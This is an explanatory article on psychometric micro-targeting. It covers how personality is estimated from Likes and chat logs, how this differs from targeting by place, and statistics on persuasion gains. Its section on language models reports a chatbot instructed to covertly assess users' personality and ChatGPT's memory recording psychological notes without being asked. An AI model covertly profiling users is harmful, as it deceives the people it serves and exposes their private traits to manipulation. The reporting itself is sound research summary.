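# Psychometric micro-targeting: how messages are tailored to personality, how this differs from macro-targeting, and how well it persuades

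## What is psychometric micro-targeting?

Psychometric micro-targeting means estimating people's personalities, usually from records of what they do online, and sending each person a message that suits their estimated personality. Researchers also call it psychological targeting. Companies can use it to sell products, and political campaigns can use it to win votes or to discourage the other side's supporters from voting. The premise is that the same words and pictures may persuade one person but not another, partly because their personalities differ.

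Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested personality-tailored Facebook ads for a British beauty retailer. They used five ads for extraverts, who enjoy company and excitement, and five for introverts, who tend to be quieter and more reserved. One extravert ad read "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)". One introvert ad read "Beauty doesn't have to shout", as Matz and Kosinski (2019) recount in *Using Consumers’ Digital Footprints for More Persuasive Mass Communication*. Over seven days, the team showed each kind of ad both to women whose Facebook activity suggested extraversion and to women whose activity suggested introversion. Women who saw an ad that matched their inferred personality were about one and a half times as likely to buy something as women who saw the other kind, though very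 few bought anything.

### Collecting, inferring, sending

Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe*, divide micro-targeting into three steps. The sender collects personal data, uses it to find groups likely to respond to a certain message, and sends those groups tailored messages online. The data can be of any kind, including a person's location or the political issues they care about. Psychometrics is the measurement of mental characteristics, so micro-targeting is psychometric when the sender uses the data in the second step to estimate a psychological trait.

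The beauty campaign used a database of millions of users' Facebook Likes and their scores on a personality questionnaire. A Like is a user's click of approval on something such as a page, band or television series. It is one kind of digital footprint, a record left by online behaviour. For each Like, the team computed the average extraversion of the people who had clicked it, then picked the ten Likes with the highest averages and the ten with the lowest. "Making People Laugh" was on the extravert list, and "Stargate", a science-fiction series, was on the introvert list.

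Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, but it did let them select users by Likes, so the team aimed its ads at people associated with the Likes on each list. A Like used this way is a proxy, an observable feature that stands in for a trait the advertiser cannot select directly. The team never learned any individual woman's score. Each woman was in one audience or the other because of a single Like, so Matz and colleagues regard their results as a conservative estimate of what a sender with people's full histories could do.

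Micro-targeted audiences can be large. This campaign reached about 3.1 million people and sorted them into just two groups. Dobber and colleagues distinguish micro-targeting from ordinary targeting more by how alike the advertiser believes the audience members are, on some characteristic that makes them open to the message, than by the size of the audience.

### Targeting and tailoring

Targeting chooses who receives a message, and tailoring changes what the message says. Dobber and colleagues give an example of targeting without tailoring, in which a Green Party sends the same message to everyone in one Amsterdam neighbourhood, chosen because turnout there was low at the last election but the Green vote was high. The party would be doing both if it skipped the people who would never vote Green and wrote one message for residents who want cheap solar panels and another for those who want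 cars out of the city centre. A psychologist who has already recruited her participants and gives each one the version that fits their personality is tailoring without targeting. Messages can also be tailored to people's situation, such as where they are or the time of day, which Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) call context matching in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*.

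Researchers use the terms in this field inconsistently. In *Persuasive Political Targeting*, Druckman (2023) uses "targeting" only for deliberately fitting a message, its source or its setting to the audience, so most of what he calls targeting is tailoring. His definition excludes a campaign that identifies likely voters and sends them all a general reminder to vote. He argues that a broader definition would cover nearly all political persuasion, since nearly all of it is strategic.

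A campaign that both chooses its audience and tailors its message can do well because its words worked, or because it found people who would have bought anyway. The beauty experiment deals with this by showing both kinds of ad to both audiences. If extraverts simply buy more make-up than introverts, they will do so whichever ad they see, so this difference alone gives the ads matched to personality no advantage.

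### The Big Five and how a score works

Extraversion belongs to the Big Five, the standard trait model in personality psychology. The other four are openness (a preference for novelty over the familiar), conscientiousness (being organised, productive and responsible), agreeableness (being considerate and trusting) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety, sadness and other negative emotions). The labels vary between questionnaires. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality" because "neurotic" still suggests illness in everyday speech. It also renamed openness "open-mindedness" because people outside psychology often take openness to mean sociability.

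Respondents read short phrases, such as "Is outgoing, sociable" or "Is a reliable worker", and mark how well each one describes them. Some phrases describe the opposite end of the trait, so the scorer reverses those answers before adding up the score. Including both kinds of phrase also cancels out some people's habit of agreeing with whatever they read.

The raw total means little until someone compares it with other people's totals. The usual method is to take the person's distance from the average of a reference group and divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's scores spread:

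z = (person's score − group average) ÷ standard deviation

If a woman scores 3.9 on a five-point extraversion scale, in a group with an average of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, her score is one standard deviation above average (z = 1). If the scores follow a bell curve, she is more extraverted than about 84 in every 100 people. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) gave volunteers this kind of result after eight questions, telling them how many of 100 random people were more extraverted than they were and how many were less.

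Extraversion is a continuum, and most people sit somewhere near the middle. Many of these studies use the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a free collection of questionnaire items. Its maintainers suggest treating anyone within half a standard deviation of the mean as average, which covers about 38% of people, and caution against sorting respondents into types. Advertisers still sort people, because they have to choose which ad to show each person. Matz and colleagues took their Likes from the two extremes of the scale and left open whether the benefit of a matching ad grows steadily from the middle outwards.

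### Why use a trait when opinions are available?

Knowing what someone thinks about gun control helps a campaigner argue about gun control, but does very little to help a company sell a crossword app. A broad personality trait is of some use for both. Matz and colleagues, for example, used extraversion to write ads for cosmetics and, in another experiment, for a puzzle game. Traits are also fairly stable, so one estimate can serve for several campaigns, and they add information beyond age and sex. Jacob Hirsh, a management researcher at the University of Toronto who tested personality-based phone ads, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles* that he was interested in characteristics that cut across demographic categories.

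This breadth reduces accuracy, a problem personality psychologists call the bandwidth-fidelity tradeoff. Soto and John explain that a broad trait such as conscientiousness helps to predict many different outcomes, while a narrow one such as tidiness predicts the few outcomes closest to it more accurately. So a sender should expect the Big Five to help somewhat on almost every subject but to help a lot on very few. Druckman's review also covers messages that campaigns fit to people's social identities, moral values and issue priorities, and one of these may well be a better basis than personality for tailoring a particular argument.

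### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence on personality matching comes in a handful of measures, and the beauty campaign is a convenient place to learn them. A matched message is one for the recipient's own trait level, and a mismatched message is one for the opposite level. Adding up the groups that Matz and colleagues report gives these totals:

| | Matched ad | Mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|
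| People reached | 1,576,505 | 1,553,488 |
| Clicks | 5,210 | 5,136 |
| Click-through rate | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Purchases | 238 | 152 |
| Conversion rate | 0.015% | 0.010% |

The click-through rate is the share of people reached who clicked on the ad. The conversion rate is the share of people reached who went on to do what the advertiser wanted, in this case buy something. Matz and colleagues calculate both rates this way in their results table, but a footnote in the same paper defines them per showing of the ad, which would give lower figures whenever someone saw an ad more than once. In this campaign, matching the ad to personality affected purchases but not clicks.

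A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. The matched ads raised the conversion rate by about 0.005 percentage points, or roughly five extra buyers for every 100,000 women reached. This is also a relative increase of about 54%. Headlines can correctly use either figure, so it helps to check which one is meant. Studies of political attitudes often ask people to rate a policy or candidate from 0 to 100, and shifts on that scale are also measured in points.

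The odds ratio compares two groups on a yes-or-no outcome. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. For the beauty campaign it is 1.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.25 to 1.90. When an event is this rare, the odds are almost identical to the probability, so the ratio can fairly be read as "1.54 times as likely". For common events, the odds ratio can be far from the ratio of probabilities. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that people who had just received their extraversion result could tell which ads were aimed at them 90% of the time, against 64% for a comparison group. That is 1.4 times as often, but the odds ratio is about 5.

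Correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1. Researchers use it to check inferred traits against questionnaire scores and to compare results across different experiments. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues pooled 702 experiments that matched messages to people's goals, values and similar motives, some of them tied to personality. The average advantage for matched messages was r = .20, which they convert to an odds ratio of 2.08. At that ratio, if half the audience would agree after the comparison message, about 68% would agree after the matched one.

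Some experiments compare matched messages with mismatched ones, and others compare them with a generic message meant to persuade everybody. Comparing matched with mismatched messages can show that fit matters, but it can't separate the help that a good fit gives from the harm that a bad fit does. Comparing matched with generic messages is closer to the decision a real advertiser faces, since no advertiser would choose to send introverts an ad made for extraverts when a decent ad for everyone is available. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found an average effect of r = .30 when the comparison message conflicted with people's motives and r = .17 when it was generic. They treat the gap as preliminary evidence because it comes from comparing different experiments, but the direction makes sense, since generic messages are usually written for the average person and so already fit much of the audience.

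The beauty experiment compared matched ads with mismatched ones, so its 1.54 does not directly measure how the retailer would have done with one good ad. For the puzzle game, Matz and colleagues compared a tailored ad with the company's standard one. They showed both to a single, mostly introverted audience, so the tailored ad may simply have been the better ad for anybody. Their supplementary analysis suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

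### From market segments to myPersonality

Advertisers fitted messages to audiences long before they had personality data. Cosmetics companies place few ads in motorcycle magazines, as Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues point out, and parties have long divided voters into blocks. In the 1960s and 1970s, market researchers went beyond age and income and used surveys to identify "psychographic" segments, groups of consumers with similar values, interests and lifestyles. A company could learn from a survey that a segment existed and roughly how big it was, but not which of a magazine's readers belonged to it. Psychologists could classify people in laboratory studies by giving every participant a questionnaire, but nobody can do that with millions of strangers.

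Researchers got round this by collecting questionnaire scores and online records for the same people, then looking for patterns that would carry over to everyone else. The best-known source of such data is myPersonality, the database behind the beauty campaign. David Stillwell, then a student, created it in 2007 as a Facebook app that let people take personality tests and see their results at once, and Michal Kosinski joined him in 2009. By the time they closed it in 2012, six million people had taken a test, according to Stillwell and Kosinski (2015), on the *myPersonality Project website*. Users could also choose to donate data from their Facebook profiles. About 40% did so according to the website, and about 30% according to Kosinski, Matz and colleagues (2015), in *Facebook as a Research Tool for the Social Sciences*. Either share comes to around two million profiles.

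The University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre regards the answers as unusually honest because feedback was the only reward for taking part. That is plausible, but the sample has biases. Kosinski and colleagues acknowledge that it favours people with many friends, because the app spread from friend to friend, and that Facebook's users were younger and better educated than the general population. They also note that nearly 100,000 participants were over 55, enough to correct for age by weighting.

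Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing the data in April 2018, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had profiled voters with Facebook data. They say that in 2014 they turned down a researcher who wanted their data for his work with the firm. Facebook suspended the app in April 2018 and banned it permanently in August, according to *Facebook Bans Second App Ever Over Privacy Issues* (Fleishman, 2018). Researchers who already had copies of the data kept using them. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (2024) used ChatGPT to estimate the Big Five traits of 1,000 myPersonality users from their status updates.

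## How does it differ from targeting by place or situation?

A sender can adapt a message to people's location or circumstances without knowing anything about their personalities. A pharmacy can advertise hay-fever tablets in towns with a high pollen count, and a café can advertise soup on cold days. Politicians did this long before they had databases. Druckman recounts that in the 1948 American presidential campaign, Harry Truman toured eleven states by train and sent observers ahead to each stop to learn what worried people there. Everyone at a given stop then heard the same speech, regardless of personality.

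### Where the term "macro-targeting" comes from

Bemmann, Mayer and Mayer (2023) briefly describe the history of targeting in *Leveraging Mobile Sensing Technology for Societal Change Towards more Sustainable Behavior*, a short workshop paper about using phone data to encourage greener habits. In their account, advertisers and election campaigns first adapted messages to location, then to people's situations, such as being at work or at leisure, and finally to the individual's personality. They call adapting ads to location "macro targeting" and the later "individual" methods micro-targeting. Targeting by situation falls somewhere between the two in their account.

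Researchers often use different labels for the same kind of targeting by place. Dobber and colleagues call it "regular" targeting when the Green Party sends one message to a whole neighbourhood. Chouaki, Bouzenia and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Online Micro-targeting Practices of Small, Medium, and Large Businesses*, call it "generic" targeting when an advertiser selects people only by location, age, gender or language. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* counts a campaign aimed at people with the same postcode as micro-targeting. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Online Political Microtargeting*, say one benefit of microtargeting is that a farmers' party can save money by advertising only in rural areas.

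Macro-targeting is most usefully defined as adapting messages to a place or situation that many people share, such as a region, the weather or the time of day, while micro-targeting adapts them to each person's own characteristics. Situations count as macro because people share them regardless of personality. An umbrella seller, for example, can advertise when it rains without knowing who is extraverted or introverted.

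### How the two compare

| | Macro-targeting | Psychometric micro-targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | A place or situation, such as a region, a cold day or an upcoming appointment | A trait, such as extraversion |
| Who gets the same message | Everyone in that place or situation | People with similar estimated scores, wherever they are |
| Size of the group | From one building to a whole country | From one person to millions |
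| Data needed | A map, a forecast, a clock or a calendar | Questionnaire answers or digital footprints, and a way of getting from one to the other |
| How long the variable stays true | Hours for weather, years for a home region | Usually years |
| Can recipients guess why they got it? | Often | Rarely |
| Typical error | Treating everyone in the place as alike | Misjudging the individual |

Micro-targeted audiences can be as large as the beauty campaign's, so size is a poor way to tell micro-targeting from macro-targeting. But size matters a good deal for profit. A targeted ad often costs more to show and reaches fewer people, so it has to perform better than an untargeted one to break even. In *Overwhelming Targeting Options*, Ahmadi, Abou Nabout and colleagues (2023) calculated how much better ads would have to perform for the audiences on sale at Spotify. About half of these audiences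 would need a click-through rate more than double that of an untargeted ad. Audiences that covered no more than 5% of the population would need an increase of more than about 150%, and earlier studies had rarely found increases above 100%. A sender who gives everybody one of two tailored messages loses no reach but still has to pay for the data and the second message.

According to *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025), political parties used to rely on much cruder data, such as postcodes, subscriptions and types of property. The premise of microtargeting is that detailed records of online activity predict people's behaviour better.

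People who see an umbrella ad in the rain can easily tell why they are seeing it. An ad for extraverts need not mention extraversion, so its recipients have few clues to why they were chosen. Dobber and colleagues compare online political ads with visits from local clerics, who once went to parishioners' homes to remind them how to vote. The parishioners knew exactly who was trying to influence them and could avoid the visit by pretending to be out. Facebook has a "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature, but Chouaki and colleagues note that it covers only the advertiser's criteria, not the platform's own reasons for picking that user. In a campaign like the beauty retailer's, the advertiser's criterion would be a Like for "Stargate", and few people would guess from this that they had been classed as introverts.

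Errors in personality targeting are also harder to detect. A company that advertises soup in cold cities can check the temperature, but a company that mistakes an introvert for an extravert will probably never know. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a test of data brokers, firms that sell information about consumers, in which the best broker's data reached the intended audience about 70% of the time and the worst broker's about 40%. They also found that after Apple restricted tracking on its devices, which made Facebook's data less accurate, click-through rates fell more for ads with narrow audiences than for ads with broad ones.

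### One flu campaign, run three ways

A health service that wants more people to get a flu vaccination could target its campaign by region. It could look up last year's vaccination rates and put up posters in the districts with the lowest rates, giving the address of the nearest clinic. This would require no information about individuals, but the posters would also reach many residents who have already had the vaccine.

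To target by situation, the service could write to people just before a doctor's appointment they already have. *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders* describes how two American health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger, did this in the 2020–21 flu season by texting patients who had a routine appointment coming up and had not yet had that season's vaccine. Researchers randomly assigned patients to one of 19 groups that received messages or to a group that received none. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) reports that the texts raised the vaccination rate by 1.8 percentage points on average. The campaign used quite sensitive data, because the health systems had to check medical records for appointments, allergies and earlier vaccinations. Macro-targeting can therefore use personal data, but it doesn't require a judgement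 about what a person is like.

To target by personality, the health service would need an estimate of each person's extraversion and at least two messages. The one for extraverts might mention seeing friends all winter without passing anything on, and the one for introverts might offer a quiet appointment with no queue. In *Generative AI for vaccine misbelief correction*, Lu (2025) tested AI-written messages for extraverts in a study of 1,435 American adults. These messages reduced belief in false claims about vaccines about as much as a high-quality generic message did. They worked best on people who scored higher in extraversion, but they didn't improve attitudes to vaccination in general. So the health service might do just as well with one good message for everyone.

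### The targeting gain

Whether it would do just as well is a question about the targeting gain, the extra persuasion from giving each group its best message instead of giving everyone the single best message:

targeting gain = average over groups of each group's best effect − best average effect of any single message

The first average weights each group by its size. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (Li and Brunskill, 2026) defines the same quantity for any kind of treatment, from medicines to job training. Shchetkina and Berman treat each person as a separate group, which gives the most that any targeting could achieve with those messages.

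Suppose half the people in a country are extraverts and half are introverts. Message A moves extraverts 3 points towards a policy and introverts 1 point. Message B does the reverse. If the government sends either message to everyone, the average shift is 2 points.

Suppose message A moves extraverts by 3 points and introverts by 1, while message B moves extraverts by 1 and introverts by 3. The country has two regions of equal size, a north that is 55% extravert and a south that is 45% extravert. In the north, A moves people by an average of 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 1 = 2.1 points, and B by 1.9. In the south, the figures are reversed. Sending A to the north and B to the south therefore yields an average shift of 2.1 points. A government that knew everyone's trait could send A to every extravert and B to every introvert, for a shift of 3 points.

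| How the government chooses the message | Average shift | Targeting gain |
|---|---|---|
| One message for everyone | 2.0 | 0 |
| By region | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| By each person's trait, known perfectly | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Choosing messages by region captures a tenth of the possible gain, because 45% of the people in each region get the message that suits them less. Trait estimates contain errors too, and targeting based on estimates that were right for 70% of people would yield 2.4 points. An experiment in this country that compared matched with mismatched messages would show a difference of 2 points (3 against 1), which is twice the true gain from targeting.

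The example also favours targeting, because each message is best for half the population. Li and Brunskill stress that a message can work better on some people than on others even when targeting would gain nothing. If message C moved extraverts 4 points and introverts 3, the government should send C to everyone. This happened with real treatments in a depression trial, where patients received a drug, a form of psychotherapy, or both. Earlier researchers had built a rule for choosing each patient's treatment from 50 facts about that patient, and the rule gave everybody both. Li and Brunskill's own test also found no significant benefit from personalising.

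Shchetkina and Berman work out what makes the gain large or small. It grows when people differ more in how they respond to the same message (σ, the standard deviation of their responses). It shrinks when the people who respond well to one message also respond well to the other (ρ, the correlation between the two), and when one message is much better on average. If two messages do equally well on average and responses follow a bell curve, their formula simplifies to:

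gain = σ × √((1 − ρ) ÷ π)

With no correlation, the gain is 0.56σ. With a correlation of 0.8 it falls to 0.25σ, and with a correlation of 1 it disappears. In the invented country the correlation is −1, the best possible case for targeting. In two large trials of flu-vaccination texts, including the one at Penn Medicine and Geisinger, Shchetkina and Berman estimated correlations of 0.80 and 0.61. The correlations are high partly because some people get vaccinated whichever text they receive.

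Shchetkina and Berman then used data on people's health and demographics, but not their personality, to choose the best text for each person. In the Penn and Geisinger trial, this would have raised the vaccination rate from 31.5% with the best single text to 37.3%, a relative gain of 18%. In the other trial, of reminders to get vaccinated at Walmart, it would have raised the rate from 31.2% to 32.4%, a relative gain of 4%. Most of the difference arose because the health systems had data that Walmart didn't, such as whether a patient had been vaccinated before. When they used only the variables that both trials had, the spread of responses in the Penn and Geisinger trial fell by two thirds, to about the same level as at Walmart. More variables do not always help, though. David Rand, who worked on a study of political messages, told MIT News that targeting on one attribute had persuaded people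 as much as targeting on several.

Measured gains also tend to overstate the benefit of the finest targeting. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) explain why in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*. Suppose two messages work equally well on everybody, but a trial measures each one's effect in each small group with a typical error of 1 point. In every group, one message will look better by luck. A sender who always picks the one with the higher estimate will overstate its effect by 0.56 points on average, although the real gain is zero. This bias, called the winner's curse, is larger for small groups because their estimates are noisier, and it is tiny for a region of a million people.

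The usual remedy is to choose the messages with one set of people and measure the results on another, as Shchetkina and Berman did. But their gains of 18% and 4% are still the best results from five statistical methods. The other four gave gains of 3% to 11% in the first trial and 0% to 3% in the second, so the 18% and 4% are probably somewhat too high. Bastani and colleagues add that testing on new people corrects the estimate but does not improve the rule for choosing messages. Li and Brunskill point out that targeting learned from limited data can therefore do worse than sending everyone the same message, although perfect targeting never can.

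### Borderline cases

If researchers used personality questionnaires to publish the average extraversion of each region, a company could send its extravert ad to the most extraverted one. This would use psychological data, but it would still be macro-targeting, because the company would know nothing about any particular resident. It would probably also gain little. If scores follow a bell curve, a region whose average is an eighth of a standard deviation above the national average has about 55% of its residents above the national average, as in the invented north. For 70% to be above it, the region's average would have to be about half a standard deviation above the national average. Assuming that a particular northerner is an extravert because the north is slightly more extraverted is called the ecological fallacy.

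Demographic segments, such as women under 30, don't fit macro-targeting, which uses places or situations, and they aren't psychological traits either. Chouaki and colleagues leave out age and gender because such broad categories tell an advertiser little. Narrower combinations are more like micro-targeting. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues quote an example from an advertising company, "fathers aged 35-44 in Texas who frequent gun enthusiast websites", which combines a place with demographics and browsing habits. DENK, a Dutch pro-immigrant party, showed ads only to people with a particular SIM card for cheap calls outside the EU, which mostly immigrants use. Dobber and colleagues reasonably call this micro-targeting, but it isn't psychometric, because DENK used the card to find immigrants, not people with a particular personality trait.

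Demographic messages can backfire when the wrong people see them. Druckman describes an experiment in which Spanish-language ads raised support for candidates among bilingual voters but lowered it among people who spoke only English. People are less likely to notice when an ad was written for a different personality.

A phone's location can serve either kind of targeting. A café that sends a voucher to every phone within 200 metres at lunchtime is macro-targeting, and it doesn't need to store the locations. A company that stores one phone's location for months has a digital footprint of its owner. Bemmann and colleagues point out that phones can record people's movements in the background, and that machine-learning models can infer personality traits from this kind of behavioural data. If the company used the owner's movements to estimate her extraversion and then chose ads to match, it would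 be doing psychometric micro-targeting, even if she saw them at home.

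## How is a person's personality inferred from their data?

Researchers can use a database such as myPersonality, which holds questionnaire scores and online records for the same people, to fit a statistical model that links patterns in the records to high or low scores. They can then use the model to estimate anyone's score from their records. These estimates are better than guessing but often wrong for individuals.

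### From Likes to a score

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used data from 58,466 American volunteers in the myPersonality database. They began with a table that had a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held 1 if the volunteer had clicked that Like and 0 if not. The average volunteer had clicked about 170, so the table contained roughly 10 million ones among 3.3 billion cells.

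A table this wide is hard to use directly. It had more columns than there were volunteers with personality scores (54,373), and a regression with more predictors than people can match every score perfectly just by fitting coincidences. So the team compressed the table with singular-value decomposition, a technique that finds columns that tend to go together and merges them into a smaller number of combined columns, called components. In symbols:

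M ≈ U Σ Vᵀ

M is the original table, each row of U describes a volunteer, each row of V describes a Like, and Σ holds the importance of each component. If people who like one fantasy film tend to like others, one component might roughly measure a taste for fantasy. The team kept the 100 most important components, which reduced the data on each volunteer from 55,814 numbers to 100.

They then used linear regression to find the weights that best turn those numbers into a questionnaire score:

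estimated trait = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

C₁ to C₁₀₀ are the volunteer's values on the components. The weights (α and the βs) are the same for everyone, but each trait has its own set. For characteristics with two possible values, such as Democrat or Republican, the team used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each value.

A model usually predicts more accurately for the people used to fit it than for new people, so the team tested theirs with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the volunteers into ten parts, fitted the weights on nine, estimated the scores of the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been left out once. Accuracy is the correlation between these estimates and the volunteers' questionnaire scores.

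The correlation was 0.43 for openness and 0.40 for extraversion, and no higher than 0.30 for the other three traits. Demographic facts were easier. Age reached 0.75, and if the model had to say which of two people was the Democrat and which the Republican, it would be right 85% of the time. (Telling two people apart is easier than classifying one person alone, so this does not mean that it classified 85% of voters correctly.)

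The team also tested how many Likes the model needed. For 500 volunteers with at least 300 Likes each, they made estimates from one randomly chosen Like, then two, and so on up to 300. Estimates from even one Like were better than chance, which is why advertisers can use single Likes to select an audience. Each additional Like improved the estimates less than the one before.

The link between a Like and a trait is often not obvious. A Like for "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, and people who liked "Hello Kitty" tended to be high in openness and low in conscientiousness. Fewer than 5% of the users the team labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied mostly on popular pages with a weaker connection to being gay, such as "Britney Spears". Avoiding the obvious Likes therefore does little to hide a characteristic.

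### Computers against friends and spouses

A correlation of 0.4 is hard to judge without a comparison. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou et al., 2015) compared a model's estimates with the opinions of people who knew the volunteers. According to *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, which reused the estimates, the model was a LASSO regression. LASSO sets the weights of the least useful predictors to zero, so it handles the large number of Likes by discarding most of them instead of merging them.

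The study had 86,220 volunteers. The computer's estimates correlated 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' judgements. Stanford University (2015) reported that the model needed 10 Likes to judge someone more accurately than a work colleague could, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average Facebook user had about 227 Likes at the time, so the model would typically have been more accurate than a family member but less accurate than a spouse.

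The comparison was a little unfair to the humans. Volunteers described themselves on a 100-item questionnaire, while friends and relatives rated them on only ten items, and short questionnaires give noisier scores. The model had also been fitted to thousands of other people's answers to the same questionnaire, whereas the friends and relatives had no such training. The 2013 figures may be so much lower than 0.56 partly because the earlier study used a 20-item questionnaire and half its volunteers had 68 Likes or fewer.

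Youyou and colleagues also checked the estimates against facts about people's lives, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's estimates predicted these better than the friends' judgements, and predicted some of them better than the volunteers' own scores. So the estimates seem to capture more than how people answer questionnaires. But a Like for a politician is direct evidence of someone's politics, so a model built on Likes can predict political attitudes better without measuring personality any better.

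### Accuracy across many studies

Azucar and colleagues pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis of how well social-media footprints predict the Big Five. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports their correlations as 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for openness, 0.35 for conscientiousness, 0.33 for neuroticism and 0.29 for agreeableness, with an average of 0.35. The differences between traits were small enough to be due to chance, so there is little reason to think that extraversion is much easier to infer than agreeableness.

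A second meta-analysis, by Marengo and Montag in 2020, found an average correlation of about 0.3 between predicted and measured personality. Models predicted more accurately when they combined several types of digital footprint and included demographic facts. A company that holds someone's age, sex, posts and Likes should therefore predict their personality better than one that holds only the Likes.

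### Language models

The methods above need data from thousands of people who have also taken a personality test, and few companies have such data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, remove this requirement. A researcher can give the model someone's writing and ask it to rate the writer on the Big Five. Researchers call this zero-shot inference because the model gets no examples with correct answers.

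*Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to infer personality from each user's last 200 Facebook status updates. The researchers submitted the updates twenty at a time, asked for each rating three times and averaged the results. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 (range 0.22 to 0.33) with the users' scores on a 100-item questionnaire. This is slightly below the average for purpose-built models, but anyone with access to a chatbot and a person's posts can use this method.

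A chatbot can also collect data about personality by asking questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), Peters, Cerf and Matz had 566 Americans exchange 15 turns of messages with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants knew that they were talking to an AI but not what the study was for. The researchers instructed some copies of the chatbot to assess the person's personality without revealing it, some to get to know the person, and some to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then rated each participant's personality from the transcript, and the participants filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire.

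The mean correlation between the ratings and the questionnaire was 0.44 when the chatbot was trying to assess personality, 0.22 when it was getting acquainted and 0.12 when it was acting as an assistant. Participants found the secret assessment just as natural and pleasant as the friendly chat, so a person would probably not notice being assessed. The 0.44 figure may be slightly too high, since people answered the questionnaire minutes after the conversation and a passing mood could have affected both. But the researchers used simple instructions and a short conversation, and they regard their results as a lower bound.

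Language models have had mixed results inferring personality from interviews. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites InterviewBERT, a model trained on more than three million job-interview transcripts, which had an average correlation of 0.37 on the traits of HEXACO, a six-trait relative of the Big Five. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, compared several ways of using language models on interviews and concluded that matching them to complex human attributes remains difficult. They recommend prompts designed for each trait and further training. General-purpose chatbots may still be improving at the task. *Chatbots with personality?*, a Mainz University press release from November 2026, describes a study that found seven language models could identify personality traits in texts.

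### Inferring personality from chatbot logs

The logs of millions of people's conversations with chatbots are also a digital footprint. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into one of three groups on each trait. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the model classified people correctly up to 61% of the time.

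That was its best result. For comparison, random guessing among three equal groups is right a third of the time. Cögendez and colleagues found that the model did better than random in multiple cases, which implies that it did not in others. In chats about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy for extraversion was 44% better than the baseline. If the baseline was one third, the model was right about 48% of the time.

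According to Desmarais, the model did best on agreeableness and emotional stability and did poorly on conscientiousness. The meta-analysis of social-media data found nearly the opposite order, with agreeableness last. The model also did better with longer histories, which may help explain why it succeeded on ordinary chats when GPT-4 did so poorly with 15 turns of an assistant conversation.

A chatbot company may not need to run a separate analysis. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about users to personalise its answers, and found 2,050 notes about 65 of the 80 users who supplied their data. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had created 96% of these notes without being asked, and that 52% contained psychological details. Some notes were guesses.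 For example, when one user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user loved Nirvana. OpenAI replaced this memory system in January 2026.

Different records also reveal different things. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, compared the ChatGPT logs of 212 Indian users with their Google and YouTube histories. Searches were better for estimating religion and income, while ChatGPT logs were better for age, education and voting preference. They didn't test personality, but the result fits Marengo and Montag's finding that combining sources helps.

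### What a correlation of 0.35 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in questionnaire scores that the estimates account for, which is about 12% for a correlation of 0.35. The estimates are still of some use. People whose estimated extraversion is one standard deviation above average will, on average, score 0.35 standard deviations above average on the questionnaire, and each has about a 65% chance of being more extraverted than the average person.

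Advertisers usually sort people into groups, so it is more useful to know how often the estimates put somebody in the correct half. If the estimates and the scores both follow a bell curve, the formula is:

share in the correct half = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The arcsine is in radians. For r = 0.35 it is about 0.358, and dividing by π gives 0.114, so 61% of people end up in the correct half. A coin toss would get 50%. (The 61% for the ChatGPT logs is a different measure, the best result for sorting people into three groups, and the match is a coincidence.)

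In the invented country of messages A and B, the right message moves people 3 points and the wrong one moves them 1. With estimates that correlate 0.35 with the true trait, 61% of people get the right message and 39% get the wrong one:

0.61 × 3 + 0.39 × 1 ≈ 2.2 points

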